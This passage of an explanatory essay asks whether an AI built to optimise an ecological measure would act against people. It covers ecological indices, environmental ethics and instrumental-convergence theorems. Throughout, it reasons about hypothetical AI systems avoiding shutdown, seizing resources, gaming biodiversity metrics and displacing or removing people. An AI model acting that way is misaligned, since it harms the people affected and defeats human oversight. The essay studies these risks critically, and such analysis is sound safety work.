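| Land-system change | 34% above | 48% | 0.2% |
| Nitrogen | 116% above | 38% | 7.8% |
| Phosphorus | 204% above | 31% | 15% |
| Biosphere integrity | 31% above | 67% | 0% |
| Fresh water | 43% below | no overshoot | no overshoot |

The top fifth of consumers caused between 51 and 91 per cent of the overshoot, depending on the boundary. The highest figure was for biosphere integrity, which the team measured by the loss of mean species abundance. This compares how common a place's original species are with how common they are at an undisturbed site. The top fifth live in both rich and developing countries. In some of the poorest countries, such as Burundi, even the richest tenth of the population stayed within every boundary.

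Overshoot includes only use above a limit, so the heaviest consumers can have a larger share of overshoot than of total damage. Suppose the limit is 10 units per person, and one person uses 30 while another uses 12. The first is responsible for 71 per cent of the total use but 91 per cent of the overshoot. In the study, the top tenth of consumers caused 67 per cent of the overshoot but 37 per cent of the loss of species abundance. The poorer half of the world caused none of the overshoot, but the published shares imply that it caused between 16 and 22 per cent of the loss.

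An environmental optimizer that only had to bring the world back within the limit could do so without changing how the poorer half of humanity lives. But it would have reason to change their lives too if its goal counted every ecological loss.

The figures also depend on choices that other researchers might make differently. An equal share for everyone is an ethical principle, and a lower or higher limit would change who exceeds it. The climate figures cover only carbon dioxide from energy and industry. But the EAT–Lancet Commission, an international group of food researchers, found a similar pattern in food, where the wealthiest 30 per cent of people cause more than 70 per cent of the environmental impacts, according to Columbia Climate School.

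### Indigenous lands

If people damaged nature simply by existing, nature should be declining wherever they live, and at similar rates in places with similar numbers of people. Indigenous Peoples' lands are a useful test because they make up at least a quarter of the world's land and people have lived on many of them for a very long time.

IPBES found that nature is still declining on Indigenous Peoples' lands, though generally more slowly than elsewhere. Díaz and colleagues also report deterioration in about 72 per cent of the 321 indicators that Indigenous Peoples and local communities developed to track the parts of nature that matter to them. Much of the pressure comes from mining, commodity farming, roads and energy projects that serve people elsewhere, so the decline is weak evidence that the residents' own way of life is causing the damage.

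Supporters of Indigenous rights often make a much stronger claim, that Indigenous peoples' lands hold 80 per cent of the world's biodiversity. Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues (2024), in *A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples*, found this claim in 348 documents, including 186 peer-reviewed articles, and concluded that it has no scientific basis. Nobody can divide biodiversity into units and count the share in a territory. Even counting species would fail, because scientists have not yet described millions of them.

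The 80 per cent figure seems to have come from misread sources. A 2001 encyclopedia chapter stated that Indigenous Peoples lived in nearly 80 per cent of the world's land ecoregions, which are large areas that each have a distinct mix of species. An influential 2008 World Bank report cited a different publication, which described only seven communities in the Philippines that had kept over 80 per cent of their original forest cover.

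Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, three of whom are Indigenous, wanted to replace the claim with evidence that would withstand scrutiny. Indigenous Peoples manage or hold rights over more than a quarter of the world's land, including at least 37 per cent of the remaining natural land. Their lands also support at least as many species as protected areas with similar habitats and locations. In *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity* (2024), Alex Shankland, a researcher on territorial rights in Brazil, accepted the findings but objected to the article's blunt headline.

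Remoteness may explain part of the slower decline, since land far from roads and markets tends to be less damaged, whoever lives there. But some ways of living increase biodiversity. Díaz and colleagues mention Central European hay meadows and Indonesian forest gardens as species-rich habitats that people created.

Extinctions accompanied or followed people's arrival in Australia and Madagascar long before industry or large populations, so small numbers and simple tools do not guarantee low impact. Even so, ways of life differ so much in their impact that what people do explains today's decline much better than the fact that they exist. Their numbers multiply the effect of what they do.

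### What people would and would not give up

The activities that premise 4 refers to vary a great deal in how much people would lose without them.

People cannot live without growing crops to eat. According to Our World in Data, plant-based foods supply about 83 per cent of the world's calories, yet the crops people eat directly occupy only 16 per cent of farmland, or about 7 per cent of habitable land. If an environmental optimizer tried to take that land, nearly everyone would have a reason to resist.

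Cattle ranching in Latin America accounted for about 42 million of the roughly 100 million hectares of tropical forest lost between 1980 and 2000, according to Díaz and colleagues. Most people who buy beef from cleared rainforest could eat something else, though many would dislike being told to. But herders in dry regions often cannot grow crops on their land, so cattle may be their only realistic source of food and income.

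Few people would object if untreated sewage stopped flowing into their rivers. But they would have to pay for treatment plants, and governments that lack the money may delay building them for decades. Almost nobody defends illegal fishing in public, yet in 2011 it amounted to as much as a third of the world's reported catch, so stopping it would affect the people who catch, sell and eat those fish.

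People who are not in need may also resist change. Governments subsidize damaging kinds of farming, fishing and energy production, and recipients may fight to keep the money even where reform would benefit the whole economy. Tian and colleagues estimate that pressure on biodiversity would return to within its limit if the top fifth of consumers cut their consumption to the level of the group's lowest consumers, roughly the threshold for a high-income country. These people could give up the most without hardship, but Tian and colleagues warn that their political power may allow them to resist.

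This weakens premise 4 as a claim about humanity but strengthens it as a claim about particular groups. It also affects whom an environmental optimizer would confront. As in the river valley, resistance would matter to the optimizer only if it lowered a plan's chance of success. The optimizer might therefore move poor farmers off their land before trying to reduce the consumption of the rich, even if the rich did more of the damage, because the farmers would be less able to stop it.

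## How the measure of nature decides whether people count against it

An environmental optimizer works from an ecological measure, the number or index its designers chose to represent the condition of nature. If people lower that number, the system has a reason to change what they do. Ecologists have not settled on one measure. *Can we bend the curve* (Aschi, Dekker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers that project the future of global biodiversity and found 35 different indicators in them.

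The best-known indicators show that nature has declined, including four described in WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026). But an optimizer would use an indicator to choose a future, and indicators that all show past decline can still rank possible futures differently.

To see how the measures differ, suppose a river valley once had four animal species: trout, herons, newts and hares. Farming has since halved the numbers of trout, herons and newts, doubled the number of hares, and introduced non-native pheasants.

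### Mean species abundance

Mean species abundance (MSA) comes from GLOBIO, a computer model developed largely at PBL, the Netherlands' environmental assessment agency. It is the measure that Tian and colleagues used to work out whose consumption harms the biosphere. Like most such measures, it needs a reference state, the condition that counts as undamaged. For MSA this is an undisturbed natural site:

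MSA = average, over all original species, of (abundance now ÷ abundance when undisturbed), with no ratio allowed above 1

MSA, which IPBES calls "an indicator of naturalness", does not count new species or increases in existing species above their undisturbed level. GLOBIO's developers explain that species which thrive on disturbance would otherwise inflate the score. In the valley, the hares therefore score 1 instead of 2 and the pheasants are left out, so the MSA is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.625. Under this measure, people can repair damage but cannot raise a site's score above that of an undisturbed site.

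Nobody can count every species everywhere, so GLOBIO estimates MSA from human pressures. An older version, which Weltagrarbericht's *Looking Into the Future for Agriculture and AKST* sets out, gives each pressure a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

MSA = land use × nitrogen pollution × infrastructure × fragmentation × climate change

Suppose a place has a factor of 0.6 for land use, 0.9 for fragmentation (the splitting of habitat into small patches) and 0.95 for nitrogen, and no other pressures. Its MSA is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51. Removing all three pressures gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, the maximum.

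Multiplication also means that an optimizer gains more from removing a human pressure when fewer others remain. If it removes the pressure from nitrogen first, the score rises from 0.513 to 0.54, a gain of 0.027. If it removes that pressure last, the score rises from 0.95 to 1, a gain of 0.05.

In *Projecting terrestrial biodiversity intactness with GLOBIO 4*, Schipper, Hilbers and colleagues (2019) describe the current version, which scores plants separately from birds and mammals. They count the effects of nitrogen only for plants, and those of fragmentation, roads and hunting only for birds and mammals. Where they expect land use to outweigh the other pressures, as on cropland, they count only land use. The maximum score still represents a world without these pressures. They estimate that the world's land averaged 0.56 in 2015, and expect the average to fall by another 0.02 by 2050 even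 in a future oriented towards sustainability.

The definition of MSA allows a place where people live to score 1, provided every original species is as abundant as it would be if the place were undisturbed. An optimizer that counted plants and animals directly could therefore accept villages that met this standard. But GLOBIO, the model used to estimate MSA, has no term for anything people do to help wildlife, so an optimizer that relied on it could reach 1 only by removing the pressures. One PBL technical report lists "human encroachment" as a separate pressure.

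Some measures count even more human activity as damage to nature. *Impacts of land-use management on ecosystem services and biodiversity* describes an index for Alberta, Canada, whose reference state is a computer-generated landscape with "all human footprint removed". The index covers 447 species, from birds to soil mites, and an increase in a species lowers the score just as a decrease does. An optimizer minimizing the index of human pressure in *Expansion and increase of human pressures on global land ecosystems* would gain by ending a harmless activity but not by bringing back a lost species.

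### The Biodiversity Intactness Index

In 2005 Scholes and Biggs, in *A biodiversity intactness index*, proposed a measure that gives people a different place. The Biodiversity Intactness Index (BII) also compares populations with a reference state, but the reference is the landscape before modern industrial society altered it. The formula is

BII = sum of (*R* × *A* × *I*) ÷ sum of (*R* × *A*)

where *R* is the number of species in a group, *A* is the area under a given land use, and *I* is the group's population under that land use as a share of its reference population. The sums run over all groups, ecosystems and land uses. Introduced species do not count.

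Clements, Biggs and colleagues (2025), in *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa*, date the undamaged reference state to about 1700. People had long lived throughout the region by then, so in principle the reference state includes them. But almost no records of wildlife survive from 1700, so in practice researchers use large protected or wilderness areas as a stand-in. Many of these areas have few or no residents, so the stand-in can leave people out.

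The BII also gives credit for increases. Clements and colleagues let a species score up to 2, for a population at least twice its reference level. The valley's hares therefore count in full, and its BII is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.875. Researchers report the index from 0 to 100 per cent, but the formula allows higher values. It would reach its maximum if every native species were at least twice as abundant as in 1700. Competition for food and space makes that impossible, but a system pursuing it would be cultivating native species more than restoring a wilderness.

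A gardener guided by a measure that gives every species equal weight would mostly grow plants. The African data cover about 45,000 plant species and 5,400 land vertebrates, only 102 of which are large mammals, so losing every elephant, lion and rhinoceros would barely change the total.

Clements and colleagues asked 200 experts on African wildlife to estimate how much of each group survives under each land use. They put the BII of sub-Saharan Africa at 76 per cent.

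| Land use | Average BII | Share of the region's area |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly protected land | 95% | 6% |
| Unprotected land, largely untransformed | 79% | 80% |
| Cropland | 48% | 14% |
| Settlements | 34% | under 1% |
| Timber plantations | 29% | under 1% |

Most of the region's surviving wild plants and animals live on unprotected, untransformed land, alongside people who graze livestock or use the forest. This is encouraging evidence that people and wildlife can share land, but an AI maximizing the region's score might still restrict people's use of it. Raising all of that land to the level of the protected areas would add about 13 points to the score (80 per cent of 16), while doing the same for all cropland would add fewer than 7. The gain per hectare would be greater on cropland, but the total gain would be greater on the lightly used land, which supports more than 500 million people.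 This calculation assumes that human use explains the whole difference between protected and unprotected land, which is doubtful.

Other versions of the BII treat people differently. *Annual changes in the Biodiversity Intactness Index* estimates the index for tropical forests with a statistical model that uses human population density as an input. An optimizer using that model could treat the number of people in a place as something to adjust, even though density may only be a proxy for activities that the data do not record. The paper's reference state is natural vegetation with minimal use. *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change* also includes lightly used land and regrown woodland in its reference state, which makes it easier for a populated country to count as intact.

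These choices can reverse how a whole country is rated. Rwanda and Nigeria, which have the region's highest shares of land under crops, are its least intact countries according to Clements and colleagues, at 48 and 53 per cent. An earlier global model of the same index put both above 90 per cent. An optimizer would have a lot of room to raise Rwanda's score under the Clements estimates and almost none under the earlier ones.

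### The Living Planet Index

The Living Planet Index (LPI) measures change over time instead of distance from an undisturbed state. It covers populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians that researchers have monitored, and it starts at 1 in 1970. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, set out the calculation. For each population and year, the growth rate is

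λ = log₁₀(number next year ÷ number this year)

Researchers average these rates across populations, then species, then larger groups and regions, with more weight for groups and regions that have more species. The new value of the index is

LPI next year = LPI this year × 10^(average λ)

The index averages logarithms, which gives a geometric mean, so a population that doubles exactly offsets one that halves. Its latest value, for 2022, is 0.27, an average decline of 73 per cent (Ritchie, 2026, *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*). Half of the populations were in decline, 43 per cent were increasing and 7 per cent were stable, so the average does not mean that most populations are shrinking. Nor does it mean that 73 per cent of animals have gone.

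*Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* explains that the index's founders chose 1970 as the starting year to deal with uneven data, so the choice has little to do with the health of nature. This baseline is lenient toward people, because in 1970 the world already had farms, fishing fleets and about half of today's human population.

An optimizer told to maximize the LPI would never finish, because the index has no upper limit. The index also leaves out insects and plants. Raising a population of 20 frogs to 200 adds as much to it as raising a similarly weighted population of 20,000 to 200,000, and costs much less. Toszogyova and colleagues mention earlier work in which leaving out fewer than 3 per cent of the populations, those in steepest decline, turned the overall fall into a rise. A system could therefore improve the index a great deal by breeding animals from a few collapsing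 populations, while most farming and fishing went on as before.

The formula has no penalty for human activity, so people change the score only by affecting the monitored animals. That effect can be good. McRae, Cornford and colleagues (2025) argue in *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* that the index can register recoveries, and report that populations people use have fared better under targeted management than without it. People are also vertebrates, and if the index included them, the doubling of their population since 1970 would raise it slightly.

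### Extinction risk, species counts and benefits to people

The STAR measure (Species Threat Abatement and Restoration), which Louise Mair and colleagues introduced in 2021, asks how much each threat adds to the risk of extinction. The score for reducing one threat in one place is

STAR = sum over species of (*P* × *W* × *C*)

Here *P* is the share of the species' remaining habitat that lies in the place, and *C* is the share of its extinction risk that comes from the threat. *W* is a weight for its Red List category: 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, and so on up to 4 for Critically Endangered. Suppose a valley holds a fifth of the habitat of an Endangered newt (weight 3), and farming accounts for half of the newt's extinction risk. Ending that threat in the valley would be worth 0.2 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.3.

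Unlike the other measures, STAR shows which activities do the harm. Mair and colleagues found that crop production and forestry together account for about 41 per cent of the global total for amphibians, birds and mammals. An optimizer would minimize this total, which reaches zero when every species is in the category of Least Concern. The measure doesn't require people to be gone by then. A new road could even kill many birds of a common species without changing the score. But STAR gives no weight to extinct species, so a system that only minimized the total could also succeed by letting threatened species die out. The Red List Index, a related measure, avoids this by giving extinction the heaviest weight.

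People can easily raise local species richness, the number of species in a place. New Zealand has roughly 2,000 native plant species and about as many introduced ones that now grow wild, and very few of the natives have died out. By this count, people have doubled the country's plant diversity. An optimizer told to maximize local richness everywhere would ship species around the world as fast as they could establish themselves, and human trade would help it. Global richness would probably fall, because some of the newcomers would wipe out species found nowhere else.

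*A Global Assessment of Plant and Animal Community Responses to Forest Management* reports four measures for the same managed forests, including species richness and mean species abundance (MSA). To calculate MSA, the researchers first excluded every species that was absent from the undisturbed forest.

A further option is to measure what nature does for people. IPBES uses the term "nature's contributions to people" for everything, good and bad, that living nature adds to human quality of life. It recognizes 18 kinds, including pollination, clean water, food and a sense of identity, and has no single formula for combining them. The simplest version would be

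total = sum over people of (the benefits that each person receives from nature)

If nature is measured by adding up its benefits to each person, the total is zero without people, however rich the forests are. An optimizer with this measure would have a strong reason to keep people alive and would gain from having more of them, provided nature could still supply them. The danger would be to the rest of nature, because a change that benefits people can harm other species. For example, GLOBIO has a separate model of benefits to people that counts food crops, so turning a meadow into a wheat field can raise that score while lowering mean species abundance (MSA). Díaz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in the 2019 assessment, which reported that agricultural production had grown since 1970 while 14 of the 18 kinds of contribution nature makes to people had declined.

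### One valley under each measure

The table scores the valley in three conditions. The second column assumes that farming ends, the animals return to their original numbers and the pheasants die out. The third assumes that people change how they farm, so that trout, herons and newts recover fully while the hares stay at double their original number and the pheasants remain. This assumption is demanding and affects the result. The farms were already there in 1970, and none of the native species is at risk of extinction.

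| Measure | Farmed as now | Farms removed | Farmed differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean species abundance | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| Index in which increases also lower the score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Biodiversity Intactness Index | 0.875 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Living Planet Index (1970 = 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| STAR (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Species richness | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Benefits to people | some | none | some |

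For the index in the second row, the table assumes that doubling a population lowers the score as much as halving it, so the system would remove the farms. Under MSA, removing the farms and changing them would score equally, but if the new farming left even one heron fewer than before, the system would remove them. Under the BII or the LPI, it would keep the farmers because their fields support extra hares. Under STAR, it would have no reason to act in the valley.

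The choice of measure decides whether land with people on it can ever score as well as land without them. But removing the farms also scores better than present farming under four of the seven measures. Even the more lenient measures would therefore favour removal if no better way of farming existed, or if the system failed to consider one.

### Whether people belong to the nature being protected

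A measure of nature that uses a landscape without people as its reference state treats people as outside nature. WWF's latest report instead describes people as part of a single living system. Environmental philosophers have argued for decades about whether people are part of nature, and an optimizer would count very different things depending on which of their theories it followed.

Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), held that every living organism has a good of its own and that all have equal inherent worth. He also thought that most wild plants and animals would be better off if humans disappeared, and that the community of life would probably greet the event with a hearty "Good riddance!" He did not think anyone should bring about humans' disappearance, though his remark sounds like the most extreme form of premise 3. Humans are organisms too, so they have the same worth as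 the rest, and he allowed them to defend themselves against dangerous organisms.

Taylor's theory consists of duties to individual organisms, and converting it into a sum of their good would distort it. An optimizer that added up the good of every organism with equal weight would give people almost no influence, since trees alone outnumber them several hundred to one. To follow Taylor, it would have to treat harming an organism as something it needed permission to do, rather than as a loss that larger gains could offset.

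The American forester Aldo Leopold wrote in 1949 that a thing is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), J. Baird Callicott took this principle, part of Leopold's land ethic, to mean that the community matters first and its members matter for what they contribute to it. On this reading, individuals of rarer species are more precious. Callicott suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many people as bears, allowing for the difference in size.

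If an optimizer weighted each individual by one divided by the population of its species, an animal from a species with 8,000 members would count a million times as much as a person, and all of humanity would count exactly as much as any other species. Few measures could be worse for people, even though this one includes them as full members of nature.

Tom Regan objected in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that such a view permits sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole, and called it "environmental fascism". He argued that if a rare wildflower contributed more to the biotic community than a person did, the theory would seem to allow killing the person to save the flower. Regan thought that any being whose life can go well or badly for it, including at least the more complex animals, has rights that no greater total good can override.

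For an optimizer, Regan's rights would be limits on its actions rather than part of its score. They would protect people more strongly than the penalty for displacing farmers in the earlier example, because a large enough ecological gain can outweigh a penalty. The same limits would also protect other mammals, so they would rule out killing the rats that eat seabirds' eggs on islands, which is one of the most effective conservation methods. A species as such would have no claim, so the last few rhinoceroses would have only the same rights as any other animals.

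Callicott later accepted much of the criticism. In *Beyond the Land Ethic* (1999) he argued that people's duties to nature add to their older duties to family, neighbours and humanity without replacing them. When these duties conflict, those to closer and older communities come first, unless duties to wider and newer ones protect stronger interests. Feeding a child therefore comes before saving a forest, but the survival of an ancient forest may come before loggers' profits or even their jobs.

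An optimizer built on the later view would have to weigh human interests by their strength, with survival near the top and luxuries near the bottom. It might leave subsistence farmers alone and confront the heaviest consumers instead. Its designers would still have to decide how strong each interest is, and people with a lot to lose would dispute those decisions.

In 1984, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss and his American colleague George Sessions took another position in their eight-point platform of deep ecology. The first point states that the flourishing of both human and non-human life has value. Under the third, people have no right to reduce the richness and diversity of life "except to satisfy vital needs". The fourth states that non-human life needs a substantially smaller human population to flourish, and that such a decrease is compatible with human flourishing.

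Næss expected the reduction to take centuries. An optimizer that scored only the final population would not distinguish a gradual fall in births from a sudden rise in deaths. Under the platform, the two differ because the flourishing of people alive during the decline also has value. Of all these positions, the platform comes closest to accepting premises 2 and 3 in full while rejecting any attack on people, and it rejects such attacks entirely because it counts human flourishing as well as wild nature.

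### Nature with people already in it

These theories mostly assume that nature without people is a meaningful standard. Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) give reasons to doubt that in *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*. They used a computer reconstruction of past populations and land use to classify the land at 60 dates between 10,000 BCE and 2017, in about 1.4 million cells of roughly 96 square kilometres each.

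By their estimate, people already lived on 72.5 per cent of the land in 10,000 BCE, including more than 95 per cent of temperate woodland and 90 per cent of tropical woodland. Since then, the uninhabited share has fallen from 27.5 to 19 per cent. The larger change is that people now use the land they already occupied more intensively. About half of all land now lies in grid cells where cities, crops and pasture cover at least a fifth of the area.

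Ellis and colleagues attribute today's loss of biodiversity mainly to the seizure, colonization and heavier use of landscapes that earlier societies had used for thousands of years, and seldom to people entering untouched wilderness. They also found that past land use helps predict where vertebrate species are most numerous today, especially in places that conservationists now class as natural.

One limit of the evidence is that a cell counts as inhabited if the reconstruction puts any people in it, and a few dozen hunters may not have changed 96 square kilometres much. An earlier version of the same reconstruction left 82 per cent of the land uninhabited as late as 6000 BCE, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how thinly people had spread. Ellis and colleagues think even the new version underestimates the human presence. The link between past land use and present diversity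 may also exist partly because people settled where life was already abundant. *Legacy effects of selective coppicing on forest regeneration in Bronze Age Italy* (2026) notes that researchers still debate when land management began and how far it altered ecosystems.

*Archaeological and Contemporary Evidence Indicates Low Sea Otter Prevalence* proposes that people on the Pacific Northwest coast deliberately kept sea otters away from the shellfish beds near their villages for thousands of years. If so, otters would already have been scarce near those villages when European traders arrived. An optimizer that took a coast full of otters as its reference state would count that scarcity as damage done by the villagers. If it instead used the coast as it was 1,000 years ago, the scarcity would be part of the undamaged condition.

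The date of the reference state can affect an optimizer's behavior as much as the formula does. If the date is before people reached Australia and the Americas, their presence there counts as a departure from nature, and so do extinctions that nobody can reverse. If the date is 1700, the undamaged world includes several hundred million people and their fires, herds and fields. Driving out everyone who still lives that way could then lower the score, because some species depend on how these people manage the land.

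But the history protects people less than it appears to. The human population has grown from a few million in 10,000 BCE to more than 8 billion now. An index like Alberta's, which counts increases as damage, would give humanity an extremely low score if it treated people as another species with a natural level of abundance. Callicott's comparison with bears rests on a similar idea. A measure can include people as part of nature and still count most of them as surplus, unless it also gives weight to how each person's life goes.

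## Why an ecological goal points at people and an arbitrary goal does not

The best-known stories about dangerous AI involve goals unrelated to protecting nature. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) retells one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes the Earth apart for raw material. An environmental optimizer might also come into conflict with people, but its reason would be that human activity is the main cause of the ecological decline it is meant to stop.

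People can stand in the way of an AI system's goal as interference or as a cause. They are interference if they might stop the system, for example by unplugging a paperclip machine, or if they hold resources it could use. They are a cause if what they do lowers the thing the goal measures. For example, if a system's goal is to keep up the number of fish in a lake, someone who overfishes the lake is a cause of the decline, even if that person has never heard of the system.

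An AI with an arbitrary goal has nothing to gain from acting against people once they can't stop it and have nothing it needs, but an AI with an ecological goal still gains from changing what people do for as long as their activity causes ecological decline.

### Why almost any goal could make people interference

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only as a means to something else. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones, and Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". Whatever its final goal, a capable system is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps that goal unchanged, improves itself and gathers resources.

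Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes a passage in which Bostrom applies this to a system that only calculates digits of pi. Even this system would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. People might be threats and are certainly resources. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

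None of this requires a survival instinct. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine would avoid its own death simply because "it’s hard to achieve objectives if you’re dead". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computing resources and defend itself against any attempt to interfere.

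In all these arguments, people matter because of what they might do to the system, what they own or what they are made of. Their ordinary lives don't affect how many paperclips the system makes or how many digits of pi it calculates.

### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to state part of this argument mathematically. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it as the best score an agent could reach from its current position, averaged over many possible goals.

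Suppose every state of the world gets a random score between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect a score of 0.5. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, so it can expect about 0.67. With nine states to choose from, it can expect 0.9. If power is measured by the score an agent can expect, having more options gives it more power.

A switched-off agent has only one option, which is to stay off. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and its goal gives each state a different score. If we shuffle the scores among the states in every possible way, "off" has the highest score in only a tenth of the shuffles. In the rest, the best plan is to avoid it. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind. For most ways of assigning scores in Pac-Man, for instance, an agent that maximizes its long-run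 average score should avoid the ghosts, even if the scores are nothing like the game's own.

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would take resources from others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents. Their results describe agents that find the best possible plan in a finite world they can fully observe, which real systems rarely do.

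Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to drawing conclusions about behaviour from a count of possible goals. Suppose the "off" state were replaced with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, and where it could only count sheep in different ways. The same theorems would then imply that most goals favour going in. Either that is right, and designers have an easy way to neutralize a dangerous agent, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, and counting states is a poor way to predict whether an agent would avoid the off switch.

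Thorstad also points out that power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is only the ability to reach one's own goals. Their results are equally compatible with an agent that aims to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. People kill whales by hunting them, catching them in fishing nets and hitting them with ships, so a system built only to save whales would have a reason to act against whalers, fishers and shipping companies even if it did not seek power.

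### How strong the interference reason is

Gallow tested instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires someone has drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia has to choose between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are. One of them might be gathering resources and the other dancing the Macarena. With more than two options, Gallow found three biases:

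- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.
- She is more likely to choose acts that allow further choices later.

The last bias shows up in a game where Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and she knows what they are, taking the first is her best plan only if she prefers it to the other nine, and the chance of that is one in ten.

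But a preference for later choices differs from a preference for survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and that she gets the same choice again if she survives. The preference for later choices favours playing. It also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people, because a world with other agents may give her more decisions to make.

Gallow also finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. Gallow does accept some biases, including one towards preserving one's goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

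*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the original idea. It defends the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, though it accepts that power cannot be used to rank every option an agent might face. It also argues that the theory will predict behaviour better if agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A system capable of running the planet might have that chance, but one that manages a single lake would not.

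Other critics accept that an AI might seek some power but doubt it would go to extremes. Thorstad writes that he would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI to states, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about foreigners' welfare.

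This reply works only if the agent values more than one thing. An environmental optimizer, by definition, values only the condition of nature, so no concern for people would restrain it. The reply works better as an objection to premise 1, because it gives a reason to doubt that anyone will end up with such a single-minded system.

The argument that an AI would interfere with people is therefore plausible for some very powerful systems but much weaker as a claim about every possible goal. Gallow's criticism does not weaken the argument that starts from people causing ecological decline, because he asks what we can predict about an agent when we know nothing of its desires. The designers of an environmental optimizer would know its goal because they would have chosen it.

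### People who would never interfere

A simple formula separates the two reasons:

expected score = (1 − *p*) × *G* − *d* × *h*

Here *G* is what the system would achieve if nobody stopped it, *p* is the probability that people stop it, *h* is the amount of human activity, and *d* is the harm each unit of activity does to what the goal measures. For an arbitrary goal, *d* is zero, so people can affect the score only through *p* or by holding resources that would raise *G*.

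Suppose *G* is 100, there is a 10 per cent chance that people will stop the system, and their activities do 30 points of damage to nature. Suppose a second group of people has promised never to interfere with the system, always keeps its promises and owns nothing the system could use. The table pairs each kind of system with each group of people.

| People | Paperclip maker's expected score | Environmental optimizer's expected score |
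|---|---|---|
| Might interfere, damage nature | 90 | 60 |
| Might interfere, do no damage | 90 | 90 |
| Never interfere, damage nature | 100 | 70 |
| Never interfere, do no damage | 100 | 100 |

If people never interfere with either machine, the paperclip maker already has its full 100 points and would gain nothing from getting rid of them. The environmental optimizer would still gain 30 points if their damage to the environment stopped.

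Those 30 points come from ending the damage, whether or not the people stay. Some activities, such as mowing a species-rich hay meadow, have a negative *d*, so a system that valued the meadow's plants would have a reason to keep people mowing it.

Human activity also works against some goals other than protecting nature. An AI that existed only to reduce burglary would have a similar problem, since only people commit burglaries. But few people are burglars, whereas almost everyone contributes to ecological decline by eating food from farmed land and using energy.

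The two reasons also change differently as a system becomes more capable. A weak paperclip machine has little chance of overpowering anyone and little use for a whole planet's metal. A very strong one could use the metal, but people might no longer be a threat to it. For a system with an ecological goal, people matter as the cause of decline even when the system is weak. A modest program that advises a fisheries agency may recommend a smaller catch. Human officials regularly give the same advice, and the conflicts that follow are mostly political and legal.

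### A lake with fishing in it

A standard model of a fishery makes it possible to see how much room an ecological goal leaves for people:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *hN*

The left side is the rate at which the number of fish, *N*, changes. The first term on the right is natural growth. When there are few fish, they multiply at the rate *r*. Growth falls to zero as the stock approaches *K*, the most the lake can support. The second term is the catch, where *h* now means the share of the stock that people take each year.

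The stock holds steady when growth equals the catch. Setting the right side to zero gives

*N* = *K*(1 − *h*/*r*)

and the yearly catch is *h* times that number. With *r* = 0.4 and *K* = 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Share caught each year (*h*) | Fish in the lake | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 800 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 250 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximizes the number of fish in the lake would end fishing, because even a small catch leaves fewer fish. A system that maximizes the long-term catch would let the stock fall to 500, where the lake yields 100 fish a year. It would also oppose overfishing, because taking 30 per cent of the stock each year produces a smaller long-term catch than taking 20 per cent.

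People can do much better under a threshold goal, which a system fully meets once it reaches a set level, than under the stock maximizer. If the lake has to hold at least 800 fish, people can still catch 64 a year, nearly two-thirds of the largest possible catch, while the lake keeps four-fifths of its fish.

But the threshold allows fishing without requiring it. A lake with 1,000 fish and no fishers also meets it, and the system has no reason to prefer one lake to the other. If banning fishing is easier than enforcing a quota, it may choose the ban.

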